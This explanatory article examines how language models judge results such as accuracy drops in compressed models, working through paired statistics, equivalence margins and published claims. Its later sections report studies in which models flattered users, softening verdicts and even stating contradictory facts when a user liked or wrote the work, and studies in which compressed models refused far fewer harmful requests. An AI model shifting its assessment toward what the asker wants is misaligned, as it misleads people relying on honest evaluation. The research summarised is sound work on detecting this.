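# How language models judge whether a model or a result is good, and why their verdicts lean favourable

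## What it means to call a result good or effective

People use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to assess work as well as to produce it. For example, a user might paste in a table of results, a draft or a piece of code and ask whether it is any good. An answer such as "good", "effective" or "negligible" is a verdict rather than a report of the numbers. Researchers who have compared such verdicts with the underlying evidence have often found the verdicts too favourable.

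Suppose an engineer compresses a model to reduce the memory it needs, by storing its internal numbers at lower precision or removing some of them. The original model answered 92.4% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and the compressed model answers 91.2%. The engineer gives a language model both figures and asks whether the compression is effective.

### Three ways to tell the same result

The original model got 924 questions right and 76 wrong, and the compressed model gets 912 right and 88 wrong. The engineer can correctly write that compression kept 98.7% of the accuracy (912 divided by 924), lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, or increased errors by 16% (12 extra on top of 76). None of these figures is enough to judge whether the result is good, because that also depends on how much loss the engineer can accept and what benefits the compression brought. Whether the 12-question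 difference could be due to chance is a separate question for statistical tests.

Arithmetic explains why the three figures differ. If the original accuracy is *a* and the loss is *d*, the share of accuracy kept is 1 − *d*/*a*, while errors grow by *d*/(1 − *a*). For a model that is nearly always right, the share kept hardly changes, but the growth in errors becomes very large.

In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) tested compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models and reported "recovery", the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's. Their smallest model, with its weights stored in 4 bits, had a recovery of 98.72% on one suite of academic tests, almost exactly the engineer's figure. But the original's average score was much lower than in the engineer's case, so if we read those averages as accuracies, compression increased errors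 by less than 4%, compared with 16% for the engineer.

Relative figures sometimes make a result look worse than it is. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a fall in the small model Phi-2's average accuracy from 0.617 to 0.601 as "-2.6%", which is the change relative to the starting score. A reader who takes this for percentage points will think accuracy fell by 2.6 points, when it fell by 1.6.

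| Case | Original to compressed | Share kept | Points lost | Growth in errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's model | 92.4 to 91.2 | 98.7% | 1.2 | 16% | Constructed example |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 74.06 to 73.11 | 98.7% | 0.95 | 3.7% | Kurtić and colleagues |
| Phi-2, 4-bit | 61.7 to 60.1 | 97.4% | 1.6 | 4.2% | *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* |

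Even the word "recovery" has no fixed meaning. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026), which concerns ways of repairing a model after very heavy compression, measures recovery on a scale where 0% means no improvement over the compressed model and 100% means the full accuracy of the original. Suppose the engineer repairs the compressed model, raising its accuracy from 91.2% to 91.8%. Recovery on this scale is 50%, because the repair won back half of the lost 1.2 points. By the definition of Kurtić and colleagues, it is 99.4%. The figure also depends on what accuracy is treated as zero. If the test has four options per question, blind guessing scores about 25%. When the engineer counts only the accuracy above guessing, the compressed model kept 98.2% before the repair, rather than 98.7%.

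### Why a verdict needs a standard

Anyone can conclude from the scores of 92.4 and 91.2 that the compressed model did worse on this test, but not whether it is good or bad. *Meaning and Context in Gradable Adjectives* (Syrett and colleagues, 2010) sets out a common analysis, in which an adjective such as "tall" is true of something only if its height exceeds a standard that the context supplies, typically a norm for similar things. "Taller" needs no such standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) notes that if the standard for "good" comes from context in the same way, a person could know every fact about what is better than what and still not know whether "that is good" is true.

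"Good" also depends on a purpose. A good knife is good for cutting, which the word "knife" already implies. The philosophers Paul Ziff and Stephen Finlay hold that all claims about goodness are relative to ends. Their critics reply that some moral uses of "good" do not seem relative to anything, but this matters little for compressed models, which people want for particular jobs. Even when the purpose is clear, the judgment also depends on what the thing is compared with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Four Complications about Attributive Good* gives the example of a plastic spoon that is good for a piece of plastic without being a particularly good spoon. The engineer's model could likewise be good for a 4-bit model but not good enough for the clinic that wants to run it.

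The technical definition of "effective" makes this dependence explicit. ISO 9000, the international quality-management standard, defines effectiveness as the extent to which "planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved", as quoted on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Effectiveness* page. The engineer has mentioned no planned result, so there is nothing to measure the 1.2 points against.

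The word "reduction" is also ambiguous. If it means the reduction in size, the engineer has supplied no evidence, since neither figure measures memory or speed. If it means a reduction in errors, the answer is no, because errors rose. If it means the drop in accuracy, asking whether it was effective makes little sense, because in compression that drop is a loss accepted in exchange for a smaller model.

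In machine unlearning, a drop in accuracy is the aim. The field tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model, for instance because someone has withdrawn consent to its use. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) write in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that an effective method should cut accuracy sharply on the data to forget and keep it high on the rest. If the engineer's 12 lost questions were the ones the model was supposed to forget, the same two percentages would describe a success.

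Lower accuracy on the forgotten data is not automatically better either. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) warns against minimizing it blindly and compares it with the accuracy of a model retrained without that data, since a model that never saw one particular picture of a cat may still recognise the cat. Gao and colleagues made image classifiers forget a whole class of pictures, and with one method accuracy on that class fell from 94% to 0%. But when they fitted a simple linear classifier to the model's internal features, it recognised the forgotten class 92% of the time. If the standard is that no trace of the class remains, the method failed badly. The same test on a model retrained without the class gave 77%, so measured against retraining, the excess was about 15 points.

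People who need comparable verdicts write the standard down beforehand. The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI systems, and limits how much quality a participant may give up for speed. One Llama 2 test had two categories, which required scores above 99% and 99.9% of the reference model's. For a larger Llama 3.1 model, MLCommons set the threshold at 99%. These rules mostly apply to measures of overlap between texts, but they can be applied to the engineer's test too. At 99%, the compressed model would need 915 correct answers, and it has 912. At 99.9%, a net loss of even one question would make it fail. In a later round, MLCommons (2026) used fixed floors instead, including 74.95% on a set of graduate-level science questions. If the engineer's employer had set a floor of 90%, the compressed model would pass easily.

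Published verdicts often depend on standards that are easy to miss. Kurtić and colleagues call a degradation of 1 to 3% under one 8-bit format "surprisingly low" compared with earlier papers, which had reported drops of 10% and more. That comparison is reasonable for researchers choosing between formats, but it doesn't help someone who can tolerate a drop of at most half a percent. Closeness in accuracy is itself a debatable standard, because individual answers can flip between right and wrong while the total barely changes, as Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) observed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*.

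### Where a model's verdict comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict text by running a very large body of writing through it and adjusting its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to whatever comes next. At this stage, the model continues a text the way similar texts tend to go. The writing it learned from includes careful error analyses and a great many enthusiastic abstracts.

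Developers then train the model on human preferences. In the classic version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same request and choose the one they like better. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that this procedure optimizes for approval, and people also approve of answers that are neither true nor helpful. An engineer hoping for good news, for example, may well prefer the answer that gives it.

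Models also give verdicts when no person is waiting for them. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or accepts the output of another system. Kurtić and colleagues used one for part of their comparison, in a test with 500 difficult prompts where the judge's rankings agree with human rankings 89% of the time. That agreement is useful for ranking systems, but it does not show how often the judge would accept an answer it should reject. Anyone who uses a judge to decide which answers to accept needs to know that error rate too.

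Calibration is how closely the confidence of assessments matches how often they are right. Suppose a language model assesses 100 compressed models and gives each a 90% chance of meeting a requirement. It is calibrated at that level if about 90 of them do, and overconfident if only 60 do. This test needs a requirement that each case either meets or misses, so a bare "yes, this is effective" cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated until someone specifies what would make it false.

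### Four sources of a too favourable verdict

Suppose the language model replies that the reduction is highly effective, with negligible loss. The reply might be too favourable because of sycophancy, a general favourable bias, a lenient standard the model supplied itself, or spin in the text it was given. The reply looks the same in each case, so finding the cause requires changing something and asking again.

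**Sycophancy** is shifting an answer towards what the asker seems to believe or want, or in favour of something they seem to have made. A test for it keeps the result and the question fixed and changes only the information about the asker. In one version the engineer writes "I spent three months on this", and in another the engineer writes that a competitor made the model being judged and expresses doubt about it. A sycophantic model should answer more warmly in the first version and more harshly in the second. The harsher answer helps distinguish sycophancy from general generosity, which would not produce it.

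Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran a comparison of this type on requests for personal advice. They collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people and generated advice with and without that material in the model's context. With a stored profile of the user, excessively agreeable answers rose by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI's GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. As a control, they also used synthetic conversations that belonged to none of the participants, and these still made Meta's Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable. Some of the rise evidently comes from having any conversation in the context. A test on the engineer's question would need the same control. These percentages come from advice about people's conduct and may not hold for benchmark scores.

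Another popular test is to ask "Are you sure?" and see whether the model abandons a correct answer. Batzner and colleagues point out that this test does not distinguish sycophancy from ordinary instability. A model that changes its answer under any disturbance would also fail.

**Favourable bias** is a model's tendency to rate results above what the evidence supports, whoever is asking and even when the prompt gives no hint of who that is. Detecting it requires comparing the model's verdicts with independent answers on many results, some adequate and some not, with the requirement stated for each. If the model accepts poor results much more readily than it rejects good ones, it is biased rather than simply bad at the task.

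**An unstated standard that the model fills in leniently** can produce a favourable verdict even when the model reads the evidence correctly. "Negligible" may be correct if the model took the question to be about a phone app that tolerates a loss of two points. Stating the standard both tests for this problem and fixes it. A user can tell the model that the compressed version must keep at least 99% of the original accuracy, and ask again. If the model now answers that 98.7% falls short, the leniency lay in the standard. If it still approves, the leniency has another cause. Asking the model which standard it had in mind is easier but gives weaker evidence, since it may produce a plausible standard after the fact.

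**Spin** is reporting that makes a result look better than its data show. A model can copy it from the paper or message it was given. Rewriting a report while keeping the data fixed isolates the effect of spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 30 abstracts of cancer trials, each in a spun and a neutral version. In one trial, the difference between treatments on the main outcome was not statistically significant. The spun abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the neutral one concluded that it was "not more effective". All 22 models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, raised their ratings of a treatment's benefit more in response to spin than human experts had.

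The paired abstracts differ in content as well as tone. In the same example, the neutral abstract gives figures for deaths and time to treatment failure that the spun one omits, so a model reading the spun version had less information. Spin works partly by selecting which results to report, so the experiment measures the effect of a whole style of reporting. An experiment that changed only the wording and kept every figure would measure a framing effect.

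The engineer's message could contain either type of spin. "We kept 98.7% of accuracy" leaves out the increase in errors, and a phrase borrowed from a paper may not fit the engineer's case. Kurtić and colleagues describe one 8-bit format as "effectively lossless", and their averages support this, with recovery between 99.3% and 101.2% on the academic suites. Their 4-bit version of the smallest model recovered 96.1% on the harder of those suites. If a language model called the 4-bit format "effectively lossless" too, its verdict would contradict the paper's results.

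## What an accuracy drop can show, and what published claims show

The engineer's compressed model answered 12 fewer of the 1,000 test questions correctly than the original did. On a different 1,000 questions of the same kind, the gap might have vanished or doubled. Calling the drop "real" or "negligible" is a claim about questions beyond the test, and the two accuracy figures alone cannot support it.

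### Counting the answers that changed

To judge the drop, the engineer needs to know how both models did on each question. Suppose the compressed model missed 39 questions that the original got right, and correctly answered 27 that the original missed.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 885 | 39 |
| Original wrong | 27 | 49 |

The net drop is 39 − 27 = 12 questions, or 1.2 percentage points. Churn is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, so here it is 66 out of 1,000, or 6.6%. Churn can't be calculated from the totals alone, because scores of 924 and 912 could result from 12 losses and no gains, 88 losses and 76 gains, or anything in between.

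Churn matters because it determines how much the net drop would vary from one set of questions to another. The comparison is paired because both models answered the same questions. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. The uncertainty comes from the questions where the models disagree. With *L* questions lost, *G* gained and *N* in total, the standard error of the net change (its typical sampling error) is √(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²/*N*) / *N*. For the engineer, that is 0.81 points.

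If the engineer ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as results from separate tests, the standard error would be 1.23 points. This mistake makes real drops look like noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, calculate that it inflates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 for a typical compressed model.

Some churn occurs without any compression. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command on six benchmarks containing 25,282 questions, and about 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Almost all of them were in the mathematics benchmark, where 6.6% of 5,000 answers flipped, which happens to match the engineer's churn. The cause is rounding error, which varies with the hardware, the software and even the batch of requests the computer processes together. An engineer who wants to know how much churn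 compression caused should therefore run the original model twice first.

### Testing for a drop

The statistician Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired results of this kind in 1947. It uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If compression did no overall harm, each disagreement is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. In 66 tosses, 39 or more heads would come up about 9% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the two models are equally accurate.

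Researchers conventionally say they have detected a drop only if the p-value is below 5%, so the engineer has not detected one. With 66 disagreements, the engineer would need at least 41 losses against 25 gains, a net drop of 1.6 points.

This version of the test is one-sided, meaning it can detect only harm. Kübler and colleagues recommend it for checking compressed models because it is more sensitive to losses than a two-sided test, which can also detect improvements. A two-sided test would give the engineer a p-value of about 18%.

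### Why failing to detect a drop does not show equivalence

A p-value of 9% does not mean the models are equally good, because a small enough test will fail to detect almost any drop. If the models disagree on only four questions, McNemar's test cannot reach the 5% level even when all four are losses, since equally good models would produce that result by chance more than 6% of the time. Someone could therefore declare every compressed model harmless by using very short tests.

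Medical and biological researchers often make this mistake. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of two small groups of people whose heart rates differ with a p-value of 0.28. A paper might well report that heart rate "did not differ between groups". But if differences of up to 3 beats per minute are too small to matter, the data still cannot rule out a difference that does matter. The result is inconclusive, and only more measurements could settle it.

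The engineer's result is likewise inconclusive about whether accuracy dropped at all. But the engineer probably cares more about whether any drop is small enough to accept, and the data can provide more evidence about that.

### Showing that a drop is small enough

To show equivalence, the engineer first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant. The engineer then usually runs two one-sided tests, a procedure that *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Schuirmann and Westlake. One tests the assumption that the compressed model is worse by at least the margin, and the other that it is better by at least the margin. If the engineer can reject both assumptions at the 5% level, they can conclude that the true difference is within the margin.

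An easier way to reach the same conclusion is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change and check whether all of it lies within the margin. The interval is the net change plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. For the engineer this is −1.2 ± 1.3, or about −2.5 to +0.1 points. The interval fits inside a margin of 3 points but not 2, so the engineer has shown equivalence only within the wider margin.

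From this one set of answers, the engineer has therefore not detected a drop, and has shown that any drop is smaller than 3 points but not that it is smaller than 2. The engineer can call the loss negligible if a loss of 3 points would be negligible, but not if the loss must be under 2 points.

The result also depends on churn. The three constructed cases in the table below all have totals of 924 and 912 and differ only in the numbers lost and gained.

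| Lost / gained | Churn | p-value for a drop | 90% interval, points | Within 3 points? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 4 | 2.0% | 0.006 | −1.9 to −0.5 | Shown | Shown |
| 39 / 27 | 6.6% | 0.09 | −2.5 to +0.1 | Shown | Not shown |
| 72 / 60 | 13.2% | 0.17 | −3.1 to +0.7 | Not shown | Not shown |

With little churn, the engineer would have detected a drop and also shown that it is smaller than 2 points. Both findings can hold because, as Tomek and colleagues point out, a difference can be real and still too small to matter. With a lot of churn, the engineer could show neither a drop nor equivalence, even with a 3-point margin. A language model given only "92.4% to 91.2%" cannot tell which case applies. It would need the number of questions and the churn to judge how certain the drop is, and a margin to judge whether the drop is acceptable.

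Most people who compress a model would not mind if it got better, so they can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the model is not worse by more than the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing between the two tests according to the claim, and checking the margin against a 95% interval, which is wider and therefore stricter. The engineer's 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +0.4 points, so the conclusions for margins of 3 and 2 points stay the same.

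### How many questions a claim needs

An engineer who plans ahead can estimate how large the test should be. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses a standard formula:

*n* = churn × ((1.645 + 0.842) / *m*)²

Here *n* is the number of questions and *m* is the margin as a fraction, so 2 points is 0.02. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions. At the engineer's churn of 6.6%, a margin of 3 points takes 454 questions, 2 points takes 1,021 and 1 point takes 4,081.

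These figures are too low, partly because the constant 0.842 gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success when the models are truly equal, and both succeed together only about 60% of the time. An 80% chance that both succeed requires a constant of 1.282, which raises the requirement at 2 points from 1,021 questions to about 1,410.

The formula also assumes that the true difference is zero. If compression lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, only 0.8 points remain between the true drop and a margin of 2, and the engineer would need about 6,400 questions. If the true drop is 2 points or more, a larger test will not establish equivalence, because the models are not equivalent at that margin.

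A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how many questions it needs. Singh found typical churn of 14.0% on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and 4.8% on GPQA, which has much harder science questions. By Singh's formula, a margin of 2 points therefore needs 2,164 questions on MMLU but 749 on GPQA.

### Where the margin should come from

No formula gives the margin. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect that anyone would care about. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what difference would change a decision, and give the example of a study of tired muscles. If acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to explain the muscles' loss of force, the researchers could set the margin at 0.1. A change smaller than that would rule out acidity as a sufficient explanation. Similarly, the engineer could ask how many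 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions the clinic can tolerate.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises setting the margin before seeing the data and basing it on something substantive, such as a service agreement. Otherwise the engineer could see that the interval ends at −2.5 and then claim that the limit had always been 3 points. Reporting the interval is more useful than reporting the word "equivalent", because a reader who isn't given a margin can still apply their own to the interval.

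The margin also needs a stated scale, because the same result can fall inside it on one scale and outside it on another. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, study whether medical models work equally well for different groups of patients. In one of their examples, a model detects 75% of cases in one group and 90% in the other. The ratio of the detection rates is 0.83, which is inside a margin of 0.80 to 1.25. The ratio of missed cases, 25% to 10%, is 2.5, which is far outside it. They use this margin for comparability with earlier work and stress that choosing one for practical use should be an ethical and clinical decision.

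The same thing happens with the engineer's figures. The ratio of the compressed model's accuracy to the original's has a 90% interval of about 0.97 to 1.00, well inside Watson and colleagues' margin. The ratio of their errors has an interval of about 0.98 to 1.36, which extends beyond it. So with the same 1,000 answers and the same margin, the engineer could show that the models are equivalent in accuracy but could not show that they are equivalent in errors.

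MLCommons' 99% rule is a different kind of standard because it sets a fixed cutoff for the observed score. The compressed model fell three questions short of that cutoff, so it failed this test. It might still keep at least 99% of the original's accuracy on new questions, because the 90% interval includes drops smaller than the 0.92 points that the rule allows.

### What the tests find in real compressed models

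Kübler and colleagues applied McNemar's test to compressed versions of several models and published the number of answers lost and gained. These counts are enough to calculate the 90% intervals in the table below and check for equivalence. "8-bit" here means the FP8 format. "8-bit memory" means that the model itself is uncompressed but stores its working memory of the conversation in FP8 and uses FP8 for some of its calculations.

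| Model and change | Lost / gained | Churn | Net change, points | Drop detected? | 90% interval, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, second run | 163 / 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | No | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | 1,095 / 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | No | −0.3 to +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit memory | 1,241 / 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | Yes | −1.1 to −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 1,816 / 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 | Yes | −2.1 to −1.4 |
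| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit memory | 453 / 395 | 4.2% | −0.29 | Yes | −0.5 to −0.1 |

Kurtić and colleagues called this 8-bit format "effectively lossless". The interval in the second row is narrow enough to show equivalence within half a point of accuracy on this collection of benchmarks, so the phrase is justified here for anyone who can accept that margin. Kübler and colleagues detected no drop, but that alone would not be enough to support the phrase.

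The paper's headline finding, that its tests can detect a drop of 0.3%, comes from the last row. The evidence for that drop is moderate. Kübler and colleagues combined the benchmarks in three ways and flagged a model if any of the three p-values fell below 5%, which could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. For this model the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The evidence for the two drops in Llama 3.1 8B is much stronger.

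Kübler and colleagues compared their tests with an informal rule, taken from a remark by Dutta and colleagues, that a drop of up to 2% is negligible. Every model in the table would have passed under that rule. They call the 2% figure arbitrary. The 4-bit model would have passed with a drop of 1.73 points, although chance does not plausibly explain a drop that size across 25,282 questions.

However, McNemar's test can refute only the claim that there was no drop. Someone who knows that the drop is real can still consider 1.73 points acceptable. For that 4-bit model, even the claim that the drop is below 2 points is not sufficiently supported, because the interval extends to −2.1.

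Another weakness of a fixed limit in percentage points is that the size of the drop depends on which questions are included. Suppose the engineer removes the 934 questions on which the two models agree. On the remaining 66, the original gets 59% right and the compressed model gets 41%, so the drop is now 18 points. McNemar's test gives the same p-value as before, because it uses only the questions on which the models disagree. Conversely, adding questions that both models find easy makes the drop look smaller. A margin of 2 points therefore means little unless whoever sets it also specifies the questions, which should resemble the ones the model will face in use.

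Dutta and colleagues argued that churn reveals changes that don't show up in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues reply that answers also flip without compression, and that the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B has high churn but no loss of accuracy. Which measure is better depends on what the user needs. The 8.7% churn doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the number of correct answers. But it is a real change for someone who has already checked the original model's answers and wants the compressed model to repeat them, because running the original twice gives churn of only 1.3%.

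### What published claims report

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models from public records. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 geography questions, the compressed model missed 34 questions that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed.

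The records come from a public leaderboard of models, mostly from 2023, that volunteers had compressed, and from a set of newer models that one company compressed and tested. Compression methods improved between the two, as median churn fell from 13.7% to 4.8%. But most comparisons in both were inconclusive at a margin of 2 points.

| | Older volunteer models | Newer company models |
|---|---|---|
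| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Equivalence within 2 points shown | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Difference detected | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The inconclusive share is large partly because Singh counted each subject within MMLU as a separate comparison, and some subjects have few questions. Results for the whole benchmark would be conclusive more often. The collection also contains only what people chose to publish, so these percentages do not describe compression in general.

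Singh then compared two popular methods of 4-bit compression, GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The GPTQ version of the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.28% on average and the AWQ version scored 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points that most readers would treat as equivalence. Churn was 17.66%, with 9.12% of the answers right only with GPTQ and 8.54% right only with AWQ. By Singh's formula, showing equivalence within 2 points at this level of churn would take 2,730 problems, or about 3,780 with the stricter constant. The test was therefore too small to support a claim of equivalence, but that is not evidence that the methods differ.

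GPTQ and AWQ both use a sample of ordinary text to limit the damage from compression, and Singh repeated the comparison with five different samples. GPTQ scored higher with four of them, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and AWQ scored higher with one, by 2.3 points. This combination of model and benchmark had the most extreme ratio of churn to net difference of the eight, but the winner changed with the sample in five of the eight. A confidence interval from a single compressed model does not account for this variation. An engineer has to apply a method several times to claim that the method is good, rather than just one model compressed with it.

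The scoring method can affect a model's score more than compression does. When Singh changed the rule for extracting final answers from the same text by one uncompressed model, the model's score on the maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A comparison between two models is meaningful only if their answers are scored the same way.

Finally, Singh audited published claims that a compressed model matches its original. The claims came from research papers, descriptions released with models, and software companies' documentation. Of 17 candidates, 16 met the criteria Singh had fixed beforehand. None of the 16 stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words, such as "negligible" or "matches", and the other six gave a measured result, such as a recovery percentage. One company's document noted that "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact" and set no limit.

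None of the 16 sources released the individual answers for the tasks behind its claim, so no outsider could calculate the churn or run a paired test. Three released answers for other tasks. Five reported too little for Singh to judge whether the test was large enough, two of them because their main evidence was a chart without readable numbers.

Singh assessed the evidence that each source offered and did not call any claim false. Of the 11 tests that Singh could assess, ten had more than enough questions for a margin of 2 points, even with the stricter constant. The exception was in the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010. Even that shortfall depends on an estimate of churn, which no source reported and Singh had to infer from similar comparisons. Sixteen sources are too few to show how common these omissions are across the field.

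Singh's count of undersized tests depends heavily on the margin used. The count rose from one to five when Singh treated each source's reported change in accuracy as that source's own margin. Singh later withdrew that reading because a measured result is not a declared limit, and the count returned to one.

Language models learn from papers and model descriptions like these, and users paste them into prompts. A model that has often read "negligible degradation" without a stated margin may well use the phrase the same way when an engineer asks for a verdict. This is an inference, because neither Singh's audit of what people wrote nor the compression experiments measured how such wording affects a language model's judgment.

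### What equivalence leaves open

Kübler and colleagues note that a compressed model can be useful despite some loss of accuracy, because its value also depends on how much faster or cheaper it is. Even a well-supported claim of equivalence therefore does not settle whether the model is worth using.

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off on a laptop. One comparison was between a 3-billion-parameter version of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder, compressed to about 5 bits per parameter, and a 7-billion-parameter version compressed to about 3 bits. The smaller model solved 366 of 542 tasks and the larger one solved 363. Each solved more than 40 tasks that the other failed.

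The 90% interval for the smaller model's advantage ran from −2.4 to +3.5 points. With a margin of 3 points, Patodiya showed that the smaller model was not inferior, but not that the two were equivalent, because the smaller one might be better by more than 3 points. The larger model used about twice as much energy per solved task, or at least 1.66 times as much when Patodiya counted the whole computer. Energy matters more than the three-task difference for someone choosing between these two files.

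Patodiya discloses choosing the 3-point margin after seeing the data, and reports that the conclusions hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, which is a narrow range. At 2 points, the smaller model would no longer pass.

The same study shows why a verdict on one compressed model may not hold for a similar one. When Patodiya tested the 3-billion-parameter model in the next smaller format, it solved only 7 of the 542 tasks. A language model that judged this format by its name and called it "slightly less accurate" would be badly wrong.

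A test can also measure the wrong behaviour. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six small models with their originals. In nine of them, a measure of text quality improved or fell by less than 2 points, while the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by 12 to 68 points. Someone who tested only text quality would probably have approved these nine. In the worst case, a compressed version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.5 points higher on text quality than the original, but its refusal rate was 68 points lower. Language models rather than people labelled the refusals, but a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with about 90% of the labels it checked and did not overturn any of the nine cases.

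The engineer's accuracy test has a similar limitation, because it gives every question the same weight. Suppose the clinic can accept a drop of 3 points, and the engineer has ruled out a drop that large. The clinic would still have good reason to reject the model if many of the 39 lost questions were about drug doses and most of the 27 gained were about medical history. The engineer has to read the 66 questions to find out whether that is the case.

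## Experiments that keep the result fixed and change the question

Suppose the engineer asks a language model whether the drop from 92.4% to 91.2% is acceptable, then asks in a new conversation whether the same drop is unacceptable. The verdict should be the same both times because the figures are the same. Researchers have run many experiments like this, changing either the wording of the question or what the prompt reveals about the asker.

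If nothing else differs, the change to the prompt must have caused any systematic shift. But a single pair of contradictory answers shows very little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. Suppose the engineer asks each question 100 times, and the model treats the drop as acceptable in 80 replies to the first wording and 70 replies to the second. The change in wording has lowered the share of replies that accept the drop by 10 percentage points. An engineer who asked each question only once would get contradictory verdicts 38% of the time, but asking the first question twice would also produce a contradiction 32% of the time. A good experiment therefore repeats the same question to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

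Some researchers remove the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely next word, but its answers can still depend on meaningless details. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rewords problems without changing their correct answers, then counts how many of the model's answers go from wrong to right and how many go from right to wrong. If the two counts are about equal, the model is unstable rather than biased. In one example, the correct answer was 188 mm under every wording, but Microsoft's Phi-4 replied to one version that it did not have enough information.

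### Telling the model who likes or wrote the work

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments on how the asker's stake affects a model's verdict. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on short arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. A language model had written the arguments, with instructions to include a logical error. The user expressed no opinion in the baseline version, but in the others added a sentence such as "I really like the argument", "I really dislike the argument" or "I wrote the argument".

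GPT-4 then compared each new comment with the baseline comment and chose the more positive one. If the added sentence made no difference, GPT-4 would choose the new comment about half the time. Comments tended to be more positive when the added sentence said the user liked or had written the text, and more negative when it said the user disliked it. The pattern appeared even for maths solutions, which are either right or wrong.

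In one pair of replies, the user's opinion changed the facts Claude 2 stated as well as its verdict. The user asked about an argument that the Sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. When the user disliked the argument, Claude 2 called its premise flawed and denied that sunlight is a true mix of visible wavelengths, but when the user liked it, Claude 2 called it a strong scientific argument and confirmed the same premise.

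However, the measure counts how often a comment was more positive, not how much more positive it was. A comment that identified the same error but added a kind word would count as much as a complete reversal, so the experiment does not show how many verdicts changed. All five models are also long out of date.

### Emotional context

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in the verdict itself. It used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first commented on the actions of "the narrator", presented as a third party, and then replied to the same posts sent directly by a user. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each reply implied that the person had acted wrongly, and its labels agreed well with those of three human experts on a sample.

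When replying to the person concerned, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical judgments. Lenient judgments rarely became critical, whereas many would have if the judgments were merely unstable. GPT-5, for example, dropped 58 of its 143 critical judgments but became critical in only 2 of the 57 cases it had judged leniently.

The asker's stake may not explain all of this shift. The prompt about the narrator explicitly asked for a comment on the narrator's actions, while the other version contained only the post, so a model might have withheld criticism partly because it was not asked for an evaluation. People on this forum generally want a judgment, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

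The test of emotional context is better controlled because the post and the request stay the same. Li and colleagues added a description of the user's recent mood to the model's background instructions. Compared with no description, the share of critical judgments that disappeared rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when the user was described as lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. The increases were largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 17 to 25 points depending on the mood.

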